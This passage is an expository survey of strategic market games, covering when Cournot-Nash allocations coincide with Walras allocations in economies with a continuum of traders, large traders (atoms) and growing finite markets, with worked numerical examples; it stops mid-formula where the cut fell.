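With share bids, $\bar b_{ij}$ is positive exactly when a group of traders of positive size holds some of good $i$ and consumes some of good $j$. If a chain of positive $\bar b_{ij}$ leads from every good to every other, the Walras allocation is also a Cournot-Nash allocation.

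If the share bids fail to link the goods, no other bids that lead to the same allocation can link them. A trader who offers good $i$ for a different good $j$ must own some $i$. She also ends up with some $j$, because she can offer only her original holdings and so keeps whatever she receives. She would therefore also offer $i$ for $j$ under the share formula. We can thus tell whether a Walras allocation is a Cournot-Nash allocation from what each trader initially owns and finally consumes, without searching through other bids.

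If almost every trader starts with some of every good, all entries of the matrix are positive, because somebody must consume each good and whoever does also owns all the others. The two sets of allocations then coincide whatever the traders' tastes, as long as the assumptions in the table hold. A net matters only when many traders lack some of the goods.

Share bids produce an odd equilibrium when everyone has the utility function from the example and holds 4 units of good 1 and 3 units of good 2. Since all traders are identical, they have nothing to gain from trade, and at prices of 1 and 2 each wants exactly what she has. Yet each offers 2.4 units of good 1 for good 2 and 1.2 units of good 2 for good 1, and the two exchanges cancel, leaving her with her original bundle. Offering nothing would also be a best reply, but if everyone did that the matrix would be zero, so the Walras allocation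 counts as Cournot-Nash only because traders make offers that gain them nothing.

This doesn't make the theorem false, since the theorem is about allocations. But it does mean that the theorem gives no reason to expect traders to make the particular offers that keep the market open.

### What a net is

In an economy where each person owns only one good, such as the four-good economy with two separate pairs, the links have to come from tastes. Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2016), in *Noncooperative Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders and a Net of Commodities*, restate Codognato and Ghosal's definition of a net using a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them, where each point is a good. The goods form a net if there is at least one arrow and a path connects any two distinct goods.

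The definition leaves open what an arrow stands for. In the 2016 paper, which presents its version as a reformulation of the original condition, an arrow leads from good $i$ to good $j$ if there is a group of small traders of positive size who own good $i$ and nothing else, and whose utility functions are continuously differentiable and have the form

$$u_t(x) = v_t^j(x_j) + v_t(\text{the other goods}), \qquad \frac{dv_t^j(0)}{dx_j} = +\infty.$$

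The first part of the formula means that the benefit of good $j$ doesn't depend on how much the trader has of anything else. The second means that the first bit of good $j$ is worth infinitely more, per unit, than anything she already consumes.

Such a trader will buy some of good $j$ at any positive prices. If she had none, she could give up a little of a good she consumes, losing a finite amount of utility per unit, and gain far more from the good $j$ that this would buy. Since she owns only good $i$, she can get good $j$ only by offering good $i$ for it. A group of positive size does this, so $\bar b_{ij}$ must be positive. Every arrow in the graph therefore gives a positive entry in the matrix, and if paths connect all the goods, the matrix is irreducible.

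By 2018, Busetto and colleagues had renamed the condition a "strongly connected" set of commodities and made the definition more explicit. A path must now connect every *ordered* pair of goods, so there must be a path from good 1 to good 2 and another from good 2 to good 1. The older phrase, "any pair", could suggest that one direction is enough. If arrows led only from good 1 to good 2, the condition would not guarantee that anyone offers good 2 for good 1, and the prices might not exist. Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2026), in a paper with the same main title and the subtitle *A limit theorem*, keep the stricter wording. They also drop the separate requirement of at least one arrow, which is redundant with two or more goods.

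With three goods, three arrows can satisfy the condition. Suppose a third of the traders each own one unit of good 1, a third own one unit of good 2, and a third own one unit of good 3. Owners of good 1 have utility $x_1 + \sqrt{x_2} + 0.1x_3$, owners of good 2 have $x_2 + \sqrt{x_3} + 0.1x_1$, and owners of good 3 have $x_3 + \sqrt{x_1} + 0.1x_2$. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so arrows lead from good 1 to good 2, from good 2 to good 3, and from good 3 to good 1. When all prices are equal, an owner of good 1 buys good 2 until $1/(2\sqrt{x_2}) = 1$, which gives a quarter of a unit. Likewise, owners of good 2 buy a quarter of a unit of good 3, and owners of good 3 buy a quarter of a unit of good 1. A quarter of each good's supply is then on offer, and the matrix is irreducible even though nobody offers good 1 for good 3, good 2 for good 1 or good 3 for good 2.

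One can check the condition from holdings and tastes without first finding the equilibrium, but it is stronger than the equivalence requires. In the two-group example with holdings of 6 and 2 or 2 and 4, no one owns just one good, so the graph has no arrows. The equivalence still holds because every trader owns and consumes both goods.

### Owners who prefer their own goods

An invented two-good economy shows what can happen without a net. Groups A and B each have size 1. Each member of A holds one unit of good 1 and has utility $2x_1 + x_2$. Each member of B holds one unit of good 2 and has utility $x_1 + 2x_2$. Every trader likes both goods, but values a unit of the good she holds twice as much as a unit of the other.

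An A-trader gains $2/p_1$ from an extra unit of income spent on good 1 and $1/p_2$ if she spends it on good 2. She is willing to sell good 1 only if

$$\frac{1}{p_2} \ge \frac{2}{p_1}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p_1}{p_2} \ge 2.$$

By the same calculation, a B-trader is willing to sell good 2 only if $p_1/p_2 \le 1/2$. At any price ratio between one half and two, everyone is happy to keep what she has. Autarky, the allocation in which no one trades, is therefore a Walras allocation, and it is the only one. If the ratio were above two, A-traders would want to exchange all their good 1 for good 2, but B-traders wouldn't sell. If it were below one half, the roles would be reversed.

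Only A-traders own good 1 and only B-traders own good 2, so for the matrix to be irreducible, some A-traders must offer good 1 for good 2 and some B-traders must offer good 2 for good 1. A-traders would do so only if the price ratio were at least two, and B-traders only if it were at most one half. The game therefore has no Cournot-Nash equilibrium, although the economy has one Walras allocation.

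Suppose, for example, that all traders offer a tenth of a unit. Both goods then have the same price, and an A-trader ends up with 0.9 units of good 1 and 0.1 of good 2, which gives her a utility of 1.9. If she withdraws her offer, the price doesn't change and her utility rises to 2. Every other trader has the same incentive to withdraw, but once almost everyone does, the market closes and the resulting profile is not an equilibrium under the definition.

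A slight change in tastes restores the equivalence. Give A-traders an extra $\delta\sqrt{x_2}$ of utility and B-traders an extra $\delta\sqrt{x_1}$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number. Arrows now lead both ways between the goods. At equal prices, an A-trader buys good 2 until

$$1 + \frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{x_2}} = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_2 = \frac{\delta^2}{4}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, each trader exchanges a hundredth of a unit, and her utility is 2.01 instead of 2. The offers link the two goods, so this is a Cournot-Nash equilibrium, and its allocation is Walrasian. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, so does the volume of trade, and the Cournot-Nash allocations of these economies approach autarky. But autarky is not a Cournot-Nash allocation of the economy with $\delta = 0$, because no offers remain there.

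The counterexample fails the requirement that trade between the goods actually take place. It does not reveal market power, because no trader in it can influence a price at which others trade, and the allocation that the game excludes is a competitive one.

Tastes can also link the markets without infinite marginal utility. If we swap the utility functions of A-traders and B-traders, everyone prefers the good she doesn't own. At equal prices all traders exchange their whole holdings, and the matrix is irreducible even though all utilities are linear.

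The 2018 paper by Busetto and colleagues contains a related example from their earlier work. In that example, the small traders have the same tastes as groups A and B, but with any number $k > 1$ in place of 2. There are also two large traders, one owning only good 1 and the other only good 2. That economy has no Cournot-Nash equilibrium either.

### Existence as a by-product

The equivalence is informative only if the two sets are not empty. Aumann proved in 1966 that an atomless economy has a Walras equilibrium, and Gérard Debreu later generalized the result. The assumptions in the table are sufficient for a Walras equilibrium to exist. If the goods also form a net, one can compute the spending shares in any Walras allocation and use them to construct the bids of a Cournot-Nash equilibrium. Codognato and Ghosal therefore describe existence as an easy corollary of their theorem.

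Sahi and Yao could not take this shortcut because, with finitely many traders, a Walras allocation is generally not a Nash allocation. They had to construct an equilibrium directly, with the help of an outside agency's small offers.

Utility need not be quasi-concave in the continuum, because a large population can smooth out individual demand. Suppose everyone has half a unit of each of two goods and utility $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. At equal prices, a trader's best bundles are one whole unit of good 1 or one whole unit of good 2, and both are better than her initial bundle. With three traders, the market cannot clear at equal prices, because there are one and a half units of each good and each trader wants a whole unit of one or the other. It cannot clear at unequal prices either, because all three want the cheaper good. In a continuum of total size 1, half the traders can choose good 1 and the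 other half good 2. Those who want good 1 offer their good 2 for it, and the others do the reverse. They offer a quarter of a unit of each good in total, so the prices are equal and the Walras allocation is Cournot-Nash.

In this example, each trader has two best bundles, and incentives don't determine which one each trader should choose. If the bundles are assigned carelessly, they may have no total, as with the sellers earlier who were indifferent between offers. The share formula reduces this to a problem about demand. Busetto and colleagues, in proving existence for markets that also contain large traders, first choose one best bundle for each small trader so that the choices have an integral. The measurability assumption makes this possible. The shares then turn these bundles into bids whose totals also exist.

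### When the rules differ

In their 2008 paper, Busetto and colleagues use the same construction for a continuum in which some traders are passive. They place traders on two intervals, $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$. Those on the first take prices as given, and those on the second make bids as in the window game, knowing that prices will adjust to the first group's demand. The allocations of this Cournot-Walras model again coincide with the Walras allocations. Making some traders passive therefore doesn't change the outcome when individual traders have no weight, although it did in Dickson and Tonin's four-trader market.

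That result doesn't require a net, but it does require that each price-taker have a single best bundle and that positive clearing prices exist whatever the bidders do. If several price vectors would clear the markets, a rule must select one. Busetto and colleagues reproduce a given Walras equilibrium by choosing a rule that selects that equilibrium's prices.

Games in which everyone bids can also differ from one another. In *Cournot-Nash equilibria in limit exchange economies with complete markets* (1997, published in a journal in 2000), Codognato compared two such games in atomless economies. Both games belong to the line of work that Shapley and Shubik began, and both have consistent prices.

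Dubey and Shapley's pay-later game also gives each good a single price, but it treats groups A and B differently than the window game does. Under the sell-all rule, each A-trader sells her unit of good 1 and bids one unit of paper money to buy it back. Each B-trader does the same with good 2. Both prices are 1, and no one is overdrawn. An A-trader would gain 2 units of utility from spending one more unit of money on good 1, so a penalty of at least 2 per unit of overdraft keeps her within her budget. The same penalty works for B-traders. Nobody wants to buy the other group's good, and autarky is an active Nash equilibrium.

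Traders in the two games behave almost identically. In the pay-later game, a trader spends the share $s_j$ of her income on good $j$, and in the window game she offers the share $s_j$ of each of her goods for it. Traders in groups A and B therefore spend all their income on the good they already own. In the pay-later game, bids of paper money give each good a price in a common unit even if no one exchanges one good for the other. In the window game, an offer of good 1 for good 1 cancels out of the clearing equations, so there is no exchange rate between the two goods.

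## What happens when some traders are large?

Codognato and Ghosal's proof works because no single trader can change the aggregate bid matrix. A trader with positive weight, called an atom, can change it. The equivalence may therefore fail in a mixed economy, where atoms trade alongside a continuum of small traders. Economists began to study such economies in the early 1970s as models of oligopolies, markets with a few large sellers or buyers. Surprisingly, their first results suggested that large traders often make no difference.

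Those results concerned the core, the set of allocations that no coalition can improve on by trading among its own members. Shitovitz (1973) proved that Aumann's theorem, which equates the core with the Walras allocations, still holds in a mixed economy with at least two atoms if all the atoms have the same preferences and holdings per unit of weight. The atoms may differ in weight, so one can own more than another. Gabszewicz and Mertens (1971) proved a similar result for atoms that are not "too big" compared with the small traders who resemble them. If all the atoms are alike, the equivalence holds as long as a group of small traders of any positive size shares their holdings and tastes.

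### How a duopoly can have a competitive core

*Atomic Cournotian Traders May Be Walrasian* (Codognato, Ghosal and Tonin, 2014) illustrates these theorems with a two-good economy. A continuum of small traders with total size 1 each hold 4 units of good 1, and everyone has utility $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$. Suppose first that a single atom of weight 1 owns all 4 units of good 2. In the Walras equilibrium, everyone ends up with 2 units of each good. But the core also contains an allocation that gives each small trader 1 unit of each good and the atom 3 units of each. The small traders then have utility 2, the same as without trade. They can't do better without the atom, because nobody else owns good 2.

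Now add a second atom identical to the first, and suppose that the two still try to hold the small traders to a utility of 2. If the atoms split the rest equally and efficiently, each gets a utility of 3.11. Either atom could do better by making a separate deal with all the small traders. That atom and the small traders together own 4 units of each good. If the small traders take 1.1 units of each, their utility is 2.10, and the atom keeps 2.9 units of each for a utility of 3.41, so both gain at the other atom's expense.

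Competition of this kind pushes the small traders' share up to the Walras level. With this utility function, the square of a trader's utility doubles when her bundle doubles. A group that owns $X_1$ and $X_2$ units of the two goods can therefore divide a total squared utility of $(\sqrt{X_1}+\sqrt{X_2})^2$ among its members as it likes. Suppose that each small trader currently gets a squared utility of $k$. An atom that recruits a fraction $s$ of them and pays them $k$ each keeps

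$$(2\sqrt{s}+2)^2 - ks = 4 + 8\sqrt{s} + (4-k)s.$$

When the atoms share the small traders equally, $s = 1/2$ and the derivative is $4 + 4\sqrt{2} - k$. An atom would therefore gain from recruiting slightly more than half of the small traders if $k$ is below 9.66, and slightly less than half if $k$ is above it. Neither change helps at $k \approx 9.66$, which is what the small traders get in the Walras equilibrium, where each has 1.66 units of good 1 and 3.31 of good 2. This calculation covers only efficient allocations that treat identical traders alike, while Shitovitz's theorem covers all allocations. But it shows that the continuum matters because an atom can recruit any fraction of the small traders, so even a slight departure from the Walras terms gives some coalition a reason to break away.

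### The same duopoly in the window game

Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts considered Shitovitz's result so counterintuitive that they questioned whether the core is the right tool for studying oligopoly. They proposed using the Nash equilibria of a market game instead, and the duopoly shows how much this choice matters. In the window game, each atom would offer 1.66 units of good 2 if it took prices as given, but it offers only 0.86 in the Cournot-Nash equilibrium. This reduces the amount of good 2 that a unit of good 1 buys from 1.41 to 0.91. The atoms' utility rises from 2.61 to 2.75, and the small traders' utility falls from 3.11 to 2.76.

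This allocation isn't in the core. One atom and all the small traders could leave the market and take 2 units of each good, which would give them all a utility of 2.83. The game doesn't allow this deal. An atom must sell any extra supply at the common market price, which lowers the price of everything it sells. A private deal with chosen partners would avoid this price drop. The core is thus a better guide where large traders can sign separate contracts with groups of customers, and the market game is better where everyone trades anonymously at one price.

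Okuno and his co-authors proved that, in their two-good model, a Cournot-Nash allocation cannot be Walrasian if two atoms of the same type consume both goods. In 2008, Busetto and colleagues made the same comparison in the window game, where small traders act as price-takers even when the market contains atoms.

### Two atoms and their small competitors

In an example by Busetto and colleagues, large and small traders sell the same good. There are two large traders, each an atom of weight 1 holding one unit of good 1. The small traders have a total size of 1. Half of them hold one unit of good 1 each, and the other half hold one unit of good 2 each. Everyone has utility $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$.

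Small traders with this utility offer half of what they own at any price, so they supply a quarter of a unit of each good in total. If the atoms also offered half a unit each, the supply of good 1 would be 1.25 units, and its price in terms of good 2 would be $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. This is the Walras price. But an atom takes its own share of supply into account, so when both atoms offer $y$, its best offer satisfies

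$$\frac{1}{1-y} = \frac{1}{y}\left(1 - \frac{y}{Q}\right), \qquad Q = 2y + \tfrac14.$$

This simplifies to $12y^2 - 2y - 1 = 0$, so $y = (1+\sqrt{13})/12 \approx 0.384$.

| | Walras | Cournot-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Each atom's offer of good 1 | 0.500 | 0.384 |
| Each small owner's offer of good 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Price of good 1 | 0.200 | 0.246 |
| Atom's utility | −2.996 | −2.846 |
| Utility of a small owner of good 1 | −2.996 | −2.790 |
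| Utility of a small owner of good 2 | 0.223 | 0.017 |

Each atom keeps $(11-\sqrt{13})/12$, or about 0.616 units of good 1. (The 2008 paper prints a plus sign here, which would leave the atom with more than it started with.)

The atoms and the small owners of good 1 have the same tastes and the same holdings per unit of weight, and they play by the same rules. Their conduct differs only because the atoms have weight. Okuno and his co-authors had asked for this kind of explanation, one that doesn't assume in advance which traders will be passive. The small owners gain more than the atoms because they sell as much as before at the higher price, while the atoms have to hold back supply to raise it.

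Busetto and colleagues first calculated this allocation in a Cournot-Walras model, which assumes that the small traders are passive, and then noticed that it is also a Cournot-Nash allocation. They also show that assuming passivity changes the outcome if the owners of good 2 have utility $x_1 + \ln x_2$ instead. Each atom still offers 0.384 units in the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, but it offers 0.424 in the Cournot-Walras model.

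The difference comes from timing. Small traders take prices as given in both models, but they can respond to the large ones only in the Cournot-Walras model. The owners of good 2 now offer less of it when good 1 becomes more expensive. In the Cournot-Walras model, an atom foresees that this response will make holding back supply less profitable. In the market game everyone moves at once, so an atom considering a deviation takes the others' offers as fixed. With logarithmic utility the small traders never change their offers, so the timing doesn't matter.

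### Large traders who sell everything

Codognato and colleagues identify exactly when an atom's market power leaves the outcome unchanged in two-good markets where each trader starts with only one of the goods. Suppose an atom ends up with some of both. In a Cournot-Nash equilibrium, the last unit it keeps of its initial good must be worth as much to it as the price marked down by its share of supply. In a Walras equilibrium, that unit must be worth the full price. Both conditions can hold only if the atom's share of supply is zero, but then it has sold nothing and can't have any of the other good. So if utility functions are smooth, a Walras allocation in which some atom consumes both goods is never a Cournot-Nash allocation.

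However, an atom that cares little for its own good may want to sell all of it. Codognato and colleagues take the duopoly with square-root utilities and change the atoms' utility to $\sqrt{x_1} + c\,x_2$. For both $c = 1/10$ and $c = 1/30$, the atoms sell all 4 of their units in the Walras equilibrium. At the Walras price, the last unit that an atom sells adds about 0.151 to its utility. But each atom supplies half the market, so selling that unit lowers the price, and once the atom allows for this, the unit adds about 0.076.

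| Value of keeping a unit | As a price-taker (last unit sold adds 0.151) | In the game (last unit sold adds 0.076) |
|---|---|---|
| $c = 1/10$ | Sells all 4 units | Sells about 2.92 units |
| $c = 1/30$ | Sells all 4 units | Sells all 4 units |

With $c = 1/30$, the unique Walras allocation is therefore also the unique Cournot-Nash allocation. The atoms can influence the price as much as before, but doing so would make them worse off.

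Codognato and colleagues prove this in general. With smooth utilities for the atoms, a Cournot-Nash allocation in such a market is Walrasian if and only if every atom ends up with none of one of the goods. An atom that sells everything despite the markdown would also sell everything without it. An atom that sells nothing has no share of supply, so it faces no markdown.

The size and similarity of the atoms do not determine whether the outcome is Walrasian. In another of the paper's examples, a single atom supplies two thirds of good 2, and a fringe of small traders with the same tastes supplies the rest. The atom sells everything and the outcome is Walrasian for $c = 1/30$, but not for $c = 1/10$. The theorem also exposes a gap in the 2008 paper by Busetto and colleagues, which claimed that two identical atoms facing a continuum of small traders with Cobb-Douglas utility never reach a Walras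 allocation. The proof assumes that each atom's marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which it is just willing to exchange one good for the other, equals the price ratio, but this need not hold for an atom that has sold all it owns.

If one atom owns all of good 2, so that there is no fringe, it receives all the good 1 on offer however little it supplies. It would always prefer to supply less, but if it supplies nothing, the market closes. The game therefore has no Cournot-Nash equilibrium with trade, even though the economy has a Walras equilibrium.

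### Trades that the atoms hold back

In the log-utility example, an atom would sell a little more of good 1 for as little as about 0.153 units of good 2 per unit, and the owners of good 2 would offer as much as 0.246. A small extra trade at 0.2 would benefit both sides, but the atom doesn't offer it because selling more would lower the price of everything it sells. The allocation is therefore not Pareto optimal, meaning another division of the same goods would make every trader better off.

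Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2018), in *Existence and Optimality of Cournot-Nash Equilibria in a Bilateral Oligopoly with Atoms*, prove that a Cournot-Nash allocation in a two-good mixed market is Pareto optimal if and only if it is also a Walras allocation. Every Walras allocation is Pareto optimal by a standard theorem of welfare economics, so the new result is that all other Cournot-Nash allocations in these markets are inefficient.

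The proof compares the market prices with a second set, the supporting prices. Every Pareto optimal allocation has supporting prices, at which each trader's bundle is the best of those that cost no more. Shitovitz had shown that this remains true with atoms. By assumption, some group of small traders always wants at least a little of both goods, so their marginal rates of substitution equal the ratio of the supporting prices. These traders also take the market prices as given, so their marginal rates equal the ratio of the market prices too. The two ratios are therefore the same, and every trader, including each atom, already has a best affordable bundle at the market prices.

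Because the small traders take prices as given, a Pareto optimal Cournot-Nash allocation must be Walrasian. Every core allocation is Pareto optimal, so under the same assumptions a Cournot-Nash allocation is in the core only if it is Walrasian. According to Busetto and colleagues, these two-good results also apply to Dubey and Shubik's game with commodity money and to the game with a trading post for every pair of goods, because all three games have the same Cournot-Nash allocations in this setting.

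They also ask whether competitive outcomes with atoms might be flukes. Dubey and Rogawski showed in 1990 that equilibria of market games with finitely many traders are inefficient for almost all utility functions. If this also held here, the chance that a Cournot-Nash allocation is Walrasian would be zero. The duopoly suggests otherwise, at least when atoms can end up with none of a good. The atoms sell everything for any value of $c$ between 0 and about 0.076, so a small change in tastes need not destroy the result.

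### Why infinitely many atoms are not enough

A market can have infinitely many large traders and still have no Cournot-Nash allocation that is Walrasian. Busetto and colleagues give an example in a 2012 paper. The large traders, called atoms, are numbered 2, 3, 4 and so on, and atom $t$ has weight $(1/2)^t$. Atoms 2 and 3 have identical tastes and identical holdings of both goods per unit of weight. All the other traders, large and small, own only good 2.

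The weights of the atoms add up to only 1/2, but atom 2 has a weight of 1/4 however many smaller atoms follow it. Atoms 2 and 3 are the only source of good 1, which everyone else wants, so at least one of them must be a net seller of it. By assumption, both end up with some of each good. The net seller therefore takes into account its effect on the price and sells less than a price-taker would.

In any economy of finite total size, only finitely many atoms can exceed a given weight, so an infinite list of atoms must consist mostly of tiny ones. Shrinking the largest atoms would restore competition.

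### Splitting the large traders

Cournot imagined more and more producers facing the same demand curve. Busetto and colleagues adapt this idea to mixed economies by replacing each atom with $n$ copies that have the same tastes and the same holdings per unit of weight. If the atom has weight $\mu(t)$, each copy has weight $\mu(t)/n$. The small traders stay as they are, so total holdings don't change with $n$, whereas replicating every trader makes the whole economy grow.

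In the log-utility example, splitting the two atoms in this way changes the condition for the best offer to

$$\left(4 - \tfrac1n\right)y^2 - \left(\tfrac32 - \tfrac1n\right)y - \tfrac14 = 0,$$

where $y$ is a copy's offer per unit of weight.

| Copies of each atom | Weight of each copy | One copy's share of supply | Offer per unit of weight | Price of good 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37.7% | 0.384 | 0.246 |
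| 2 | 1/2 | 19.5% | 0.446 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 4.0% | 0.490 | 0.203 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.4% | 0.499 | 0.200 |

The offers approach one half and the price approaches 0.2, as in the Walras equilibrium. In 2026, Busetto and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for the window game with any number of goods. They consider equilibria in which all copies of the same atom make the same bids, and show that at least one exists for every $n$. Any sequence of such equilibria has a subsequence along which prices converge to positive limits and the atoms' bundles also converge. A small trader's bundle need not converge, but it comes arbitrarily close to some bundle infinitely often. Together, these limiting bundles form a Walras allocation of the original economy.

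The theorem makes the standard assumptions about utility. Together, the small traders must own some of every good, and their tastes and holdings must link all the goods through the strong connectedness condition. The atoms don't have to meet any special conditions. In the 2012 version of the theorem, at least two atoms had to meet the conditions from Sahi and Yao's existence proof, which include owning some of every good. That excluded markets where each large trader owns only one good, which is the usual picture of an oligopolist.

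### How the small traders keep the market competitive

The proof does not need those conditions because it relies on the small traders' price-taking, which holds for every $n$. The proof first uses price-taking to show that all prices stay above some positive level as the atoms are split. If some price fell towards zero relative to the others, some small traders would own goods that kept their value, and they would demand more and more of the good that was becoming almost free. Their total demand would eventually exceed the economy's entire supply, which is impossible because they must receive what they demand in equilibrium.

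Price-taking also keeps trade from vanishing as $n$ grows. Because the limiting prices are positive, strong connectedness ensures that the small traders' offers still link all the goods in the limit, so the limiting bid matrix is irreducible. If trade between two goods did vanish, even a tiny copy of an atom might make a large share of the remaining offers and so have a large effect on the price.

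The last step is to show that each atom's limiting bundle is the best it can afford at the limiting prices. When one copy of an atom changes its bids, each entry of the aggregate matrix changes by at most a fixed amount divided by $n$. Because the limiting matrix is irreducible, small changes in the totals change clearing prices only slightly, so the copy's effect on prices also tends to zero. If the atom could afford a better bundle at the limiting prices, a copy could bid for that bundle using Codognato and Ghosal's spending shares. For large $n$, the copy would receive almost exactly that bundle and gain from the switch, which contradicts equilibrium. The argument is simpler for small traders because their deviations never affect prices.

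Busetto and colleagues illustrate the theorem with atoms of weight $1/m$ that each hold 4 units of good 1 and have utility $x_1 + \ln x_2$. Half of the small traders have the same holdings and tastes as the atoms. The other half each hold 2 units of good 2 and have utility $\ln x_1 + x_2$. As the atoms are split into smaller ones, the prices of the two goods approach $(1/4, 3/4)$.

One can check this limit by hand. A price-taker with either utility function offers exactly one unit of her good. If the atoms have total weight $M$, traders then offer $M + 1/2$ units of good 1 and half a unit of good 2, and the relative price of good 1 is

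$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{1/2}{M + 1/2}.$$

This equals one third, as the stated prices require, only if $M = 1$, so there must be $m$ atoms. The paper numbers them from 2 to $m$, but the list should run to $m+1$, because 2 to $m$ gives only $m - 1$ atoms, with a total weight of $(m-1)/m$.

With three atoms of weight 1/3, each offers about 0.795 units per unit of weight, and prices are about (0.279, 0.721). Splitting each atom into ten raises the offers to 0.978 and changes the prices to (0.253, 0.747). In the limit, owners of good 1 end up with 3 units of it and a third of a unit of good 2, whether they began as atoms or as small traders.

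The theorem doesn't cover markets where only large traders own one of the goods, such as the duopoly with square-root utilities. Busetto and colleagues leave that case for further research. They also leave open the converse, whether every Walras allocation is the limit of a sequence of Cournot-Nash allocations as the atoms are split. If the converse is false, an economy with several Walras equilibria might have some that no such sequence approaches.

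## Do large finite markets behave like the continuum?

Splitting the atoms removed the large traders' power, but those economies already contained a continuum of small traders. A real market has finitely many traders, and each has at least a little influence on prices. The continuum could be a good guide to such a market in three ways, and one can hold where another fails. First, the equilibria of the finite game might approach Walras allocations as the number of traders grows. Second, every Walras allocation might be the limit of such equilibria. Third, a trader might lose almost nothing by taking prices as given.

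### How fast market power fades

In the log-utility market with $n$ sellers and $n$ buyers, each trader ends up with $n/(2n-1)$ units of what she started with and $(n-1)/(2n-1)$ of what she bought. Her utility is the logarithm of the product of these amounts, which is

$$\frac{n}{2n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{2n-1} = \frac14\left(1-\frac{1}{(2n-1)^2}\right).$$

The Walras bundle, half a unit of each good, has a product of 1/4. Trade falls short of the Walras level by the fraction $1/(2n-1)$, and the product falls short by the square of that fraction. The last column of the table expresses the lost utility in goods, as the share of her Walras bundle that a trader could give up before she was as badly off as in the game.

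| Traders on each side | Shortfall in trade | Shortfall in the product | Loss as a share of the Walras bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 11.1% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 0.28% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.0025% | 0.0013% |

With $n$ traders on each side, each trader's missing trade shrinks like $1/n$ and welfare loss like $1/n^2$. The loss shrinks faster because a larger market has less missing trade, and each missing unit would have brought a smaller gain. With ten traders on each side, a seller would sell a little more of the good at 0.90 units of money per unit, and a buyer would pay 1.11. With a hundred, the two values are 0.99 and 1.01. The total loss over all traders also shrinks, from about 23 percent of one trader's bundle with two traders on each side to 0.25 percent with a hundred.

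The price in this market equals 1 for every $n$, so it can't show how fast prices converge. Dickson and Tonin show that the outcome of their four-trader market also approaches the Walras equilibrium as they replicate every trader. The price is 0.781 with the original four traders. Solving their conditions for larger markets gives 0.632 with twenty traders on each side and 0.619 with two hundred, compared with a Walras price of 0.618. The gap from that price again shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of traders.

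### Copies of every trader

The standard way to enlarge an economy is to replace each trader with $k$ identical copies. Sahi and Yao use this method to prove a convergence theorem for the window game with any number of goods. For each $k$ they take an active equilibrium in which all copies of a trader make the same bids. As $k$ grows, the bids and prices have at least one limit point, and every limit point is a Walras equilibrium of the original economy. If the original economy has several Walras equilibria, the equilibria of the finite economies may keep moving between the neighbourhoods of different ones.

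The main step of the proof is that one copy's bids change the average bid matrix by an amount of order $1/k$, as in the theorem on split atoms. Sahi and Yao's existence proof already required two traders with some of every good, and here they rely on those traders to keep prices positive and markets open, because they have no continuum of small traders to do so.

Equilibrium prices have a lower bound that is the same for every $k$. Suppose some goods were extremely cheap compared with the rest. For at least one of the two well-supplied traders, other people would make at least half of the bids between the cheap goods and the expensive ones. She could then gain by buying slightly more of the cheap goods, because their prices would rise too little to cancel her gain, so prices that low can't be an equilibrium. Sahi and Yao keep the markets linked by showing that a well-supplied trader always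 has a best reply in which a fixed minimum amount of her bids connects any group of goods to the others. She may have to swap some goods with herself to do so, but this doesn't make her worse off.

Replication gives weaker convergence results when each pair of goods has its own trading post. Amir and colleagues obtain convergence to a Walras equilibrium only for sequences in which prices are consistent throughout and every market remains active in the limit. For Dubey and Shubik's game with commodity money, Sahi and Yao note that convergence requires further conditions on the amount of money and who holds it.

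*Efficiency properties of strategies market games* (Dubey, Mas-Colell and Shubik, 1980) sets out axioms for an abstract market game under which every equilibrium with a continuum of traders is Walrasian. The axioms include continuity, among other conditions, but the two most important are anonymity, meaning that traders' names don't matter, and aggregation, meaning that a trader's net trade depends only on her own action and the combined action of everyone. The theorem is about the continuum, but the axioms suggest why large finite markets should resemble it. If outcomes depend continuously on the average action, and one trader moves that average by $1/n$, then her effect on everyone's terms of trade must fade as $n$ grows. A trading post has this continuity as long as both sides are busy, but near zero volume the ratio of money to goods can jump, which makes convergence delicate.

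In *Non Walrasian Decentralization of the Core*, Koutsougeras and Ziros summarise two results by Postlewaite and Schmeidler that measure closeness in other ways. Both concern a game with paper money in which traders who overspend forfeit their purchases. In 1978 Postlewaite and Schmeidler showed that the equilibrium allocations of large finite economies are approximately Pareto optimal. In 1981 they showed that each of these allocations is approximately a Walras allocation of some economy whose tastes and holdings differ little, on average, from those of the original.

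### Markets without identical copies

Real markets do not grow by adding copies of their existing traders. Koutsougeras, in *Price Taking as the Asymptotic Limit of Strategic Behavior*, also calls replication a fragile setting because the earlier theorems cover only equilibria in which identical traders act identically, which the definition of Nash equilibrium does not guarantee.

He works with Postlewaite and Schmeidler's game and lets the traders all be different. His tool is a measure of how far each of them is from price-taking. Suppose good $i$ has the price $\pi_i$, the other traders offer a total of $Q_i$ units of it, and trader $h$ buys $z_i$ units on balance, with $z_i$ negative if she is a seller. Once she allows for her own influence, one more unit costs her

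$$\pi_i\,\frac{Q_i}{Q_i - z_i}.$$

If others offer 99 units and she sells one, her personal price is 1 percent below the market price. A buyer's personal price is above the market price. Koutsougeras compares the ratios of these personal prices with the ratios of market prices, and uses the largest proportional gap as the trader's index. An index of zero means that she behaves exactly like a price-taker.

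For any sequence of equilibria with trade in every good, he finds that the fraction of traders whose index exceeds a given level tends to zero. The result requires individual holdings to stay bounded and the average holding of each good to stay positive, but it needs no assumptions about types or symmetry. A few traders can still be powerful, because someone with modest holdings can dominate a market that hardly anyone else uses.

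To cover everyone, Koutsougeras adds two conditions. Tastes and holdings must come from a compact set, so that they don't become ever more extreme as the economy grows, and the average offer of each good must stay above some positive level. With $n$ traders, every index is then at most

$$\frac{2c}{n\xi^2 - s - c},$$

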